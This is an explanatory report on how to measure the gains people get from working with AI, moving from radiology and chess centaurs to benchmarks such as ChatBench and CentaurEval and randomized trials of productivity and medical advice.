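The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen scan with disease a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 1992 Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published a method of analysis that treats both the readers and the cases as samples. If the readers aren't treated as a sample, a study of ten radiologists supports conclusions only about those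 ten.

A 2019 study in the journal *Radiology* by Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues is typical. Fourteen radiologists each read the same 240 mammograms with and without an AI system. Their average AUC was 0.87 alone and 0.89 with the AI, and the AI's own AUC was also 0.89. Uplift was therefore 0.02 and synergy about zero. The crossed design made it possible to detect such a small gain with only 14 radiologists.

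The weakness is that cancer was far more common in that study than in ordinary screening, affecting 100 of the 240 women rather than perhaps five in every thousand. Researchers include extra cancer cases because they would otherwise need tens of thousands of scans, but radiologists may read scans differently when they expect cancer in almost every second case than when they expect it once every few days.

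Older software shows how much results in practice can differ from results in the laboratory. US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998, and clinics widely adopted such systems. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 screening centres, seven of which had started using the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear improvement in cancer detection. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of screenings with and without the software and found no benefit. Unlike a later Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, neither study assigned women to conditions at random, but together their results make it hard to believe that the software helped much.

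### How many robots one person can manage

Robotics researchers took a different approach and asked how much machinery a person could keep busy. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control effectively. It depends on two times. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to give a robot its next instructions. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can then work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In the simplest version:

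Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If instructing a robot takes 10 seconds and it then works for 50 seconds, fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6, because the operator can instruct five other robots before returning to the first.

This arithmetic assumes that the operator always turns to the right robot at the right moment. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time vehicles spend waiting (WT), which changes the first term to NT/(IT + WT). With an average wait of 10 seconds, fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 3.5. In their drone simulations, published in 2008, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by as much as 67%. Most of the delay arose because operators had lost track of what was happening and did not notice that a drone needed attention.

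Fan-out is easy to estimate, and a designer can use it to decide whether to work on the robot's independence or on the controls. But it measures only how many robots one person can operate. An operator who tolerates worse performance can leave each robot alone for longer, which raises fan-out without improving anything. Fan-out would rise in the same way for a programmer who supervises several AI coding agents and stops reading their work closely.

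### Chess

Chess has the longest public record of people and machines competing as teams. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion. In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which both players could consult a computer during play. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but the León match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. This is plausible, because a tool that supplies a skill helps the player who has less of it more, but ten games are too few to prove it.

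In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to people, computers and any combination of the two. Hydra, a machine built for chess, entered, as did several grandmasters working with computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process for working with machines could beat a strong computer, and even strong players with a worse process.

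This conclusion, which many writers have since repeated, rests on one tournament and a small number of games. The teams also differed in hardware, software and preparation. To measure the amateurs' synergy, the organizers would have had to enter the same three computers on their own, perhaps playing whichever move most of the programs ranked first. Nobody did this, so the result shows that the team was strong but not how much the two men added.

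Later tournaments suggest that the human contribution shrank. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, teams with people won 53 games at a freestyle event in 2014, and engines on their own won 42. A team called Intagrand came first. At another event in 2017, an engine won and the best human-computer team came third. Win counts are weak evidence without the number of games each side played, and the strongest engine may not have competed on its own. The results are consistent with a gradual decline over the decade after 2005, but they cannot show when people stopped helping.

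A small human contribution would also be very hard to detect. Under the Elo system used for chess ratings, a player with an advantage of *d* points expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, with a draw worth half a point. If a person made an engine 20 points stronger, the team would expect about 52.9 points from 100 games against the engine alone. If 60% of the games were drawn, chance would typically shift the total by about three points, as much as the person's contribution. At the top of correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw, so the results would barely reflect a better human partner.

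### Sandwiching

Worries about safety led to the first experiments of this kind with large language models. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how people could supervise an AI that knew more than they did. She suggested practising on tasks where a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, which she called sandwiching. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge whether they succeeded.

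Samuel Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried a simple version in 2022. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that they knew to be unreliable. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about long passages that participants did not have time to read. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants with the model did substantially better than people without it, and better than the model alone, so both uplift and synergy were positive. Unlike the early editor tests and the chess tournaments, the experiment produced all three scores needed to measure uplift and synergy.

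In the same year, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested another kind of help with reading. They gave people short arguments for competing answers to questions about passages they could not read in full. The arguments did not make people more accurate. One possible reason is that a fixed argument may not address the point a reader doubts, whereas participants in a chat can ask about it.

Sandwiching also requires experts to outperform the model, and that gap closes as AI improves. Leading models now do about as well as specialists on exam questions like those Bowman and colleagues used, so repeating the experiment today would take harder tasks and experts who could still judge the answers.

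### People, practice and sites

Differences between people can be much larger than differences between tools. In 1988 the psychologist Dennis Egan reported that users differed by about 20 to 1 on common computing tasks such as programming and text editing. Suppose one person needs 200 minutes for a job and another needs 10, and a tool saves each of them 20%. If only the slower person gets the tool, the job takes 160 minutes with it and 10 without, so the tool appears to make the work take 16 times as long. If both people work with and without the tool, each shows the 20% saving. Radiologists and the TREC organizers used this design, but it is less reliable when people learn from the AI. A programmer who learns a technique from the AI in the morning may use that technique when working alone in the afternoon, which makes the measured uplift too small. Having half the participants work alone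 first does not remove the error, because people don't learn the same things from working alone.

Practice is also difficult to standardize because AI developers replace their models so often that few people could have a year's experience with the latest one. Robertson and colleagues wanted that much experience, and Whiteside and colleagues waited until people had used their experimental editor for at least three weeks before recording them. An evaluator can test beginners, or people used to an earlier model, but should say which. Roberts and Moran measured expert speed separately from novice learning, which is still a good precedent because a tool that is slow to learn may be the better choice for someone who will use it every day.

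TREC's shared control is worth reviving for comparisons across sites, provided that each site recruits many more searchers and uses many more topics than the groups did in 1997. An AI evaluation would need a control that stays the same for years. A model available only through a company's website is unsuitable because the company can alter or withdraw it, so evaluators would do better to use one whose files they can download and keep. Each laboratory could then report how much more its participants achieved with a new model than with the control.

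## Benchmarks that test people and AI together

Researchers have tried both giving existing benchmarks to human-AI teams and writing new tasks for them. Existing benchmarks have answer keys and published solo scores, but their questions usually contain everything a model needs, so the person may have little to add. New tasks can give the person more to do, but how useful the person is then depends largely on the designer's choices.

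### HALIE and RealHumanEval

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people use four language models for five tasks, including crosswords, summaries and casual conversation. Under their framework, HALIE, researchers score the finished work, record each session and ask participants how helpful or enjoyable the model was.

For one task, they recruited 342 crowdworkers and took 30 questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions often used to compare models. Each person answered half of a short quiz with one of the models and half without. People did best with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, getting 69% right, compared with 48% to 54% with the other three models. On nutrition questions, however, the model that scored lowest on its own tied with this one as the best assistant. Each subject had only six questions,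 so one or two odd ones could have produced this result.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could in an online editor. A control group had no AI. Each of the others had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Some of the 17 tasks came from HumanEval, a standard benchmark that tests models alone, and the rest involved handling data or editing existing code.

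Models with higher solo scores generally saved programmers more time, but a big lead on solo benchmarks did not lead to an equally big productivity gain. The researchers also measured how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions, which companies can easily track in their own products. This rate correlated with how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not with how well they performed using it.

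### ChatBench: exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 MMLU questions, many more than HALIE, covering mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. The main study had 650 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person answered three questions alone and nine while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Some could ask the AI straight away, while others had to try each question themselves first. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

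The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a person. Many leaderboards require the model to reply with only the letter of its answer. Scores from that format differed from the teams' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. When the models could reply at length, as they would to a user, the average difference fell to 10 points.

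The table uses the longer replies and the participants who could ask the AI straight away. The scores for people alone differ between the models because different participants used each one.

| Subject | Model | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 99 | 92 | +14 | −7 |
| | Llama | 81 | 88 | 86 | +5 | −2 |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 70 | +29 | −15 |
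| | Llama | 45 | 64 | 62 | +17 | −2 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 52 | +24 | −21 |
| | Llama | 40 | 41 | 46 | +6 | +5 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 97 | 84 | +29 | −13 |
| | Llama | 46 | 62 | 67 | +21 | +5 |
| Moral judgement | GPT-4o | 73 | 72 | 79 | +6 | +6 |
| | Llama | 79 | 49 | 72 | −7 | −7 |

GPT-4o helped people in every subject, but in four of the five it would have scored higher on its own. The positive synergies are all small enough to be due to chance, and so is the apparent harm from Llama on moral questions.

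GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone, 9 points with users who went straight to the AI, and 5 points with users who first answered on their own. Someone who chose by solo score would still have picked the better assistant, but might have paid too much for the difference. Chang and colleagues point out that a small model that runs on the user's own device could then be more sensible.

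The AI's solo accuracy predicted team accuracy much less well on individual questions. The correlation was about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If the teams had performed like the AI alone, it would have been around 0.9, even allowing for the small number of answers to each question. A formula that combined the person's and the AI's solo scores raised the correlation to only 0.55 to 0.63.

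The transcripts help explain the lost accuracy. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that a user with GPT-4o got wrong. The model had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. The user had often asked a slightly different question or left out a detail that the model needed.

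The interface may partly explain this. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, because someone with a question of their own usually has no text to paste. But their participants had the full question on screen and had to retype or paraphrase it. A student with an online worksheet could paste it in, and would probably do nearly as well as the model alone.

Conversation can also help when the AI is wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people gained 16 to 24 points on average by working with AI, and that they gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The paper calls this synergy, but this report counts it as uplift because the comparison is with the person alone. In a second dataset, people received the AI's advice but could not reply to it, and they gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. Being able to reply may explain the difference, though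 the datasets could also differ in other ways.

### CentaurEval: tasks that AI cannot do alone

*CentaurEval* calls its programming tasks "collaboration-necessary" because an AI working alone should fail them and a person working alone should be too slow. The tasks come from 45 templates in software development, machine learning and data science, at three levels of difficulty. A program built on GPT-4.1 turned each template into many versions with different numbers, names and business settings.

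To make the tasks harder for AI, the researchers left requirements vague, put essential information in diagrams or supplied old code that suggested a bad approach. They also made the task descriptions wordier to make them harder for models to interpret. To slow people down, they added repetitive coding and algorithms that few courses teach.

One task was based on a puzzle game in which matching tiles disappear and others fall into the gaps. The old code searched through every possible sequence of moves. Working alone, the AI copied this method and ran out of time. A participant told it to remove any matching pair it found and look for another, but this was still too slow. The AI then proposed checking only the rows and columns that had just changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do it. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, and the AI corrected them.

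A template had to meet two conditions to enter the benchmark:

- The baseline model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, solved at most 5% of 20 versions, which allows one success.
- Each of the other leading models, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved at most 10% of 10 versions, which also allows one success.

The 45 participants were computing students and recent graduates who regularly used AI to write code. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running Claude Sonnet 4. They worked in an online version of a standard code editor and had an hour for each task. A solution counted only if it passed every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory use.

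| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.67% | 0.2–1.9% |
| Person alone | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Person with AI | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

People solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with Copilot, while the AI solved 3 of 450 alone. Uplift and synergy are therefore both about 12 points. The two intervals for people overlap, but the same people worked in both conditions, and a test that accounts for this shows the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The researchers emphasize that the gain was largest on the hard tasks, but the numbers there are small, with people solving 2 of 30 alone and 7 of 30 with Copilot.

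The AI also used more computing with a partner, averaging 2.2 million tokens per task compared with 0.5 million alone. This probably explains little of the gap, because ten attempts at each task raised its solo pass rate only to 3.1%.

### How team tasks expire

The AI scored close to zero on its own because the researchers kept only task templates that the models almost always failed. Selecting tasks this way can turn negative synergy into positive synergy without any change in the people or the model.

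Suppose an AI solves 70 of 100 tasks alone, people solve 50 and teams solve 65. Synergy is −5 points. Of the 30 tasks that the AI failed, suppose people solve 10 alone and teams solve 12. If a benchmark keeps only those 30 tasks, the AI scores zero, people score 33% and teams score 40%, so synergy is about +7 points. A manager who saw only the second result might conclude that programmers and AI do best together, although the AI did best by itself on the full set.

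CentaurEval's participants solved more with Copilot, which is a real finding because selecting tasks in this way did not guarantee a gain. Copilot could have misled people or wasted their time. However, the repetitive coding and the one-hour limit made a gain more likely, so the 12-point difference can't be used to estimate how much Copilot helps with ordinary programming.

The solo result also goes out of date quickly. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models that Copilot's agent mode supported in July 2025. By late 2026 the leading models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and models of this generation often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. CentaurEval's tasks take an hour at most. Better models may also handle some of its obstacles, such as wordy instructions and misleading old code,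 without help. If a new model solved 60% of the tasks alone, a team using it would have to solve more than 60% to show any synergy, about twice what the teams managed in 2025.

The researchers recognize that "collaboration necessity is model-relative" and suggest using the benchmark to track how the boundary moves as models improve. Testing a new model on its own is easy because they published 450 fixed tasks that anyone can run. Testing how well people perform with it requires new participants each time, since the original teams' scores are weak evidence of what people could do with a better assistant.

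Replacing the solved tasks with harder ones would keep the AI's score low, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable. Suitable tasks would also become harder to find. People working alone already failed four-fifths of the tasks in CentaurEval, and a task too hard for a stronger model may be too hard for the person as well.

### Collaborative Gym: what the AI has to find out

A team task may stay useful as a test for longer if the person knows something that the AI doesn't. However capable a model becomes, it still has to find out what a particular traveller wants from a holiday. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) used tasks of this kind. People planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote the literature review for a research paper. They shared an online workspace with an AI agent, a program that can take actions such as searching or editing a document.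 Either partner could send messages or change the work at any time.

Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need took part in 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers compared each joint result with the work of a fully autonomous agent that received only the original request. Participants preferred the joint result in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for reviews of earlier research.

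These figures probably overstate the teams' advantage. The participants were judging work they had helped to produce, and the autonomous agent never received the preferences they expressed along the way. A longer initial request might have narrowed the gap. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the results don't show whether some of the travellers would have planned a better trip by themselves.

Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in 65% of the sessions, such as an agent not saying it had finished. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by asking again about something the user had already answered. In a separate test, 20 travel planners and 20 data analysts tried the same agent with and without a rule that the partners must take turns. In both groups, 70% preferred working without turns, so a benchmark that fixes a single interface may misjudge a model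 that would do well with another. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) later ran the software with simulated people.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) focuses on communication. A person and an AI solve a puzzle together, which requires them to establish what each is referring to and clear up misunderstandings. Tests with people showed patterns familiar from studies of human pairs, along with clear differences. A task like this can reveal why a team fails, but a high score would not show that the model is useful in an office.

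### UpBench: expert feedback on freelance jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is built from 322 jobs that clients posted and paid for on Upwork, the freelance marketplace that employs the researchers. The jobs were fairly simple, with a fixed price and clear requirements, and included translation, data entry, engineering and web development. Experienced freelancers turned each job description into a checklist of 5 to 20 items, such as a word limit or the columns that a spreadsheet must contain.

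An AI agent first attempted the job alone. A freelancer then graded the work against the checklist and explained what was wrong. If the work failed, the agent could use these comments to try again. A job counted as complete only if the work passed every item marked critical or important.

| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 points |
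| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 points |

The completion rate could not fall in this design, because agents never repeated a job they had already passed. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. If GPT-5 had a 19.6% chance of passing each failed job on a second attempt, its completion rate would rise to 0.196 + 0.804 × 0.196, or about 35%, without feedback, which is slightly more than it achieved with feedback. The true effect of a second attempt is probably smaller, because an agent that fails a job once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test second attempts without feedback, so their results don't show how much the freelancers' comments helped.

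They also give a formula for deciding when feedback is worth its price. If a cheaper method succeeds with probability *s*₁ at a cost of *c*₁, and a better one succeeds with probability *s*₂ at a cost of *c*₂, the better method pays off for jobs worth more than:

V* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/(*s*₂ − *s*₁)

For Claude Sonnet 4, if feedback cost an extra $10 per job on average, the threshold would be 10/(0.512 − 0.398), or about $88. If second attempts without feedback would have produced half the gain, the threshold for the feedback itself would double to about $175.

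### Which comparisons the benchmarks allow

Of the five main benchmarks below, only three provide everything needed to calculate both uplift and synergy on the same kind of task.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Person alone | AI alone | Measures available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALIE (questions) | Existing benchmark | Yes | Yes | Uplift and synergy |
| ChatBench | Existing benchmark | Yes | Yes | Uplift and synergy |
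| CentaurEval | Written for teams | Yes | Yes | Uplift and synergy |
| Collaborative Gym | Chosen for teams | No | Yes | Gain over the AI alone |
| UpBench | Real freelance jobs | No | Yes | Gain over the AI alone |

A gain over the AI alone is necessary for synergy but doesn't prove it. If an AI completes 20% of jobs, a team completes 34%, and a freelancer would have completed 90% alone, the team beats the AI but does worse than the freelancer would have without it.

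Open competitions have the same limitation. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day data science contest in which people could use any AI tools they liked. The organizers later ran AI systems alone on the same challenges to see where they would have ranked. More than 400 people or groups registered, but only 29 teams, with 80 members, made successful submissions. Those who finished were probably more skilled or more determined than those who didn't, and nobody competed without access to AI. Unlike a laboratory study with a fixed interface, a contest like this can show what committed people achieve with tools they choose, but it gives no estimate of uplift.

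Benchmarks with real participants are most useful for showing how a particular kind of collaboration succeeds or fails. In ChatBench's transcripts, users often left out information the model needed, which a developer could address by training the model to ask for it. The size of the improvement from AI help is much harder to apply to other settings. In ChatBench, help from GPT-4o raised scores by 29 points in high school mathematics and 6 in moral judgement, so a different mix of subjects would have given a different average improvement for the same people and model.

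The benchmarks are also better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking models of similar quality. In a ChatBench pilot study with 100 participants, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and they dropped the smaller model from the main study. A company choosing between two leading models would have the same trouble telling them apart.

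## Randomized trials of AI assistance

A randomized trial can use work that people were going to do anyway, whereas a benchmark has to supply its own tasks. For example, a screening clinic can randomly choose which X-rays go through new software, and a programmer can toss a coin before each bug fix to decide whether to use AI.

Nobody can observe one person's uplift directly. A person has two possible results on a task, Y(1) with the AI and Y(0) without it, and someone who has done the task once is no longer new to it. With random assignment, however, the difference between the groups' average results estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), with a standard error of:

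√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their results. In about 95% of trials, the true average lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

The experimenter has to count all participants in their randomly assigned groups, even if some people in the AI group ignore the AI. Dropping those people would leave an AI group that is partly self-selected. Trials therefore usually measure the effect of having access to an AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

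### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what they would do and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

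| | AI alone (average) | Person with AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | At most 34.5% | 47.0% |
| Chose the right response | 56.3% | At most 44.2% | About the same as with AI |

The models scored well on medical questions on their own, but people who consulted them did no better than the control group at choosing a response and did worse at naming a condition. With the best of the three models, people scored about 12 points below the control group on naming conditions. A hospital or regulator that looked only at the models' solo scores would have expected a large improvement.

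The transcripts show that accuracy fell in two stages. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% of its conversations, which accounts for a loss of roughly 30 points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Accuracy then fell by roughly another 30 points because users often left the relevant condition out of their final answer. The models typically suggested several possibilities, and users had to choose among them without medical training.

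These are 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions. More medical knowledge would have made little difference to the first row of the table, since the models already got nearly 95% right when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients did not predict these failures. The result may not apply to real patients, mainly because the participants were not ill. Someone with a severe headache knows things about it that a written scenario leaves out, and has a stronger reason to read the answer carefully.

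### Novices with difficult biology questions

A trial with a similar comparison had the opposite result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, to learn how far AI might help an untrained person misuse biology. The AI group could use several leading 2025 models together. The control group could search the internet but had to avoid its AI features. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

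Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so they were right around three and a half times as often with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is wide but well above 1, which would mean no effect.

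Only part of this study was a randomized trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with programming experience to conditions for the longer coding tasks. The other ten people answered the questions in six of the eight task sets, alternating between working with and without AI and so serving as their own controls. However, they could see which condition came next and may have carried over what they learned from the AI. Because the effect is so large, these flaws probably distort its estimated size more than its direction.

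The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, as in the medical trial. Unlike the participants in that trial, the biology novices had hours to try again and could compare several models' answers. Their questions were also so hard for the control group that almost any competent help would have raised the score.

### Thirteen models and a control group

Both of these trials compare AI with no AI, so they reveal little about how much a better model would help. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) also randomized which model people used, as Merali had done earlier with translators. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers received one of 13 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or no AI. They did tasks such as correcting a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, which took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals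 graded the work out of 7. Acceptable work earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more earned another $15.

Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, after adjustment for profession and task. Without adjustment, the gain is almost the same, from 3.61 to 4.17. The adjusted gain has a standard error of 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 points.

The effect on speed is less clear. People with AI finished 143 seconds (about 10%) sooner, but the standard error was 116 seconds, so this could easily be chance. Merali puts more emphasis on earnings per minute, which rose by 81%. Both figures can be correct because average earnings per minute are pulled up by people who finish very quickly. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task and so earn $0.60 a minute. With AI, one takes 5 minutes and the other 40. Their average time falls by only 10%,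 but their average earnings per minute almost triple, to $1.69. An employer who pays both people by the hour would save 10%. The 81% figure also depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted averages, $0.98 and $1.47 a minute, give a rise of 50%.

The paper's best-known result is that each year of model progress cut the time for a task by 8%. To calculate this, Merali related the time people took to their model's release date, measured in months since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 15% a year. A more serious problem is that the calculation places the control group at month zero, as though having no AI were the same as having a model from November 2022. If every model had cut a 25-minute task to 22 minutes, newer models would have been no improvement on older ones, but a line from the control group at month zero to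 the models released later would still slope downwards.

When Merali included the control group and measured model progress by release date, grades on analysis and writing tasks rose by 0.38 points per year of progress. The rise disappeared when Merali compared only people who had AI and measured progress by training compute instead. Among AI users, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% reduction in task time, but the interval runs from 16% faster to 6% slower. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI improved people's work, but much weaker evidence that newer models made them faster than older ones did.

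Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation multiplies three numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and the gain on each exposed task (175%). The last number combines the 81% rise in earnings per minute with five years of 8% annual time savings. Using the 10% saving in average time instead of the 81% would reduce the gain per task to about 69% and the total to about 8%. The lower figure ignores any improvement in quality, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of uplift measure.

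Total earnings, including bonuses, rose by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants could use the AI only through a text chat with few tools, so the $0.34 figure is a poor guide to the gains from current AI agents, which can operate such software themselves.

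### Why better models did not produce better work

Merali also had the graders mark work that 11 of the models produced alone on the analysis and writing tasks. The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, but the grades of people using the models did not rise. The table shows how this affects uplift and synergy, using approximate grades.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
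|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.5 | 3.3 to 3.7 | 4.3 | +0.8 | +0.6 to +0.8 |
| Strongest models | 3.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | 4.3 | +0.8 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

Readers have questioned the flat result because a line drawn by eye through the plotted averages seems to rise by about 0.3 points per tenfold increase. Merali replies that the statistical estimate gives more weight to models with more participants and corrects for some models having received harder tasks by chance. The estimate is −0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.33 to +0.27. Team grades could therefore have improved undetected at half the rate of the models' own grades, but probably not at the full rate.

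The paper explains this by arguing that people can improve work that is at most slightly better than their own, but make much better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. Laziness can't fully explain the result, because participants would usually have earned the $15 bonus by submitting a top model's answer unchanged. The average grade was 4.3, so many missed a bonus they could have earned with less effort.

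The participants may have failed to recognize a good answer, as Merali suggests, or they may never have received one. When the models worked alone, they received the complete task, whereas participants decided what to type. The users in ChatBench and the medical trial often left out information that the model needed. If Merali's participants did the same, the model's answer in the chat might have deserved only a 4, and the participant would not have made it worse.

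Graders could tell these explanations apart by scoring the models' replies in the participants' conversations. If those replies scored 6 and the final work scored 4.3, people made good answers worse. If the replies scored about 4, the problem started with the prompts, and a model that asked for missing details might fix it. The remedies differ, so it is too early to conclude from the flat line that users should leave the work alone.

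### Assigning tasks instead of people

When a few experts each have many tasks to do, an experimenter can randomize the tasks. For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers, each with years of experience on a large public software project. The programmers listed 246 bug fixes and other changes they wanted to make, which took about two hours each on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

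The programmers defined each task before the coin toss, which prevents a common error. AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces, so counting lines or completed jobs may show a gain when nothing useful has changed. Becker and colleagues instead compared the expected time to finish a task under each rule:

S = (time with AI allowed)/(time with AI not allowed) − 1

The programmers expected AI to reduce their task time by 24%, and after the trial they believed that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

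The slowdown was measured with tools from February to June 2025, which were far weaker than current ones. Becker and colleagues said at the time that later models might speed up the same programmers. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable answer because many programmers refused to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

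The programmers' mistaken belief is likely to matter for longer. They had just worked both with and without AI, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. In a 2026 METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work from AI tools. METR thinks there are reasons to doubt the size of that figure. A company that evaluates an assistant by asking its staff how much time they save could make the same error.

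The design also has limits. The programmers reported their own working times, though screen recordings allowed some checking. They could also choose not to use AI when the rule allowed it, so S measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. Programmers who used it only when it was sure to help should have lost little time, which makes the slowdown more surprising. The 16 programmers were also a narrow group, since they all knew their projects extremely well. A newcomer might have gained from an AI that could explain unfamiliar code.

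### Two models on one research task

If people won't work without AI, an experimenter can give everyone AI and randomize which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Each participant used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They each had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

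People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result, and an experimenter could later test a new model on the same task.

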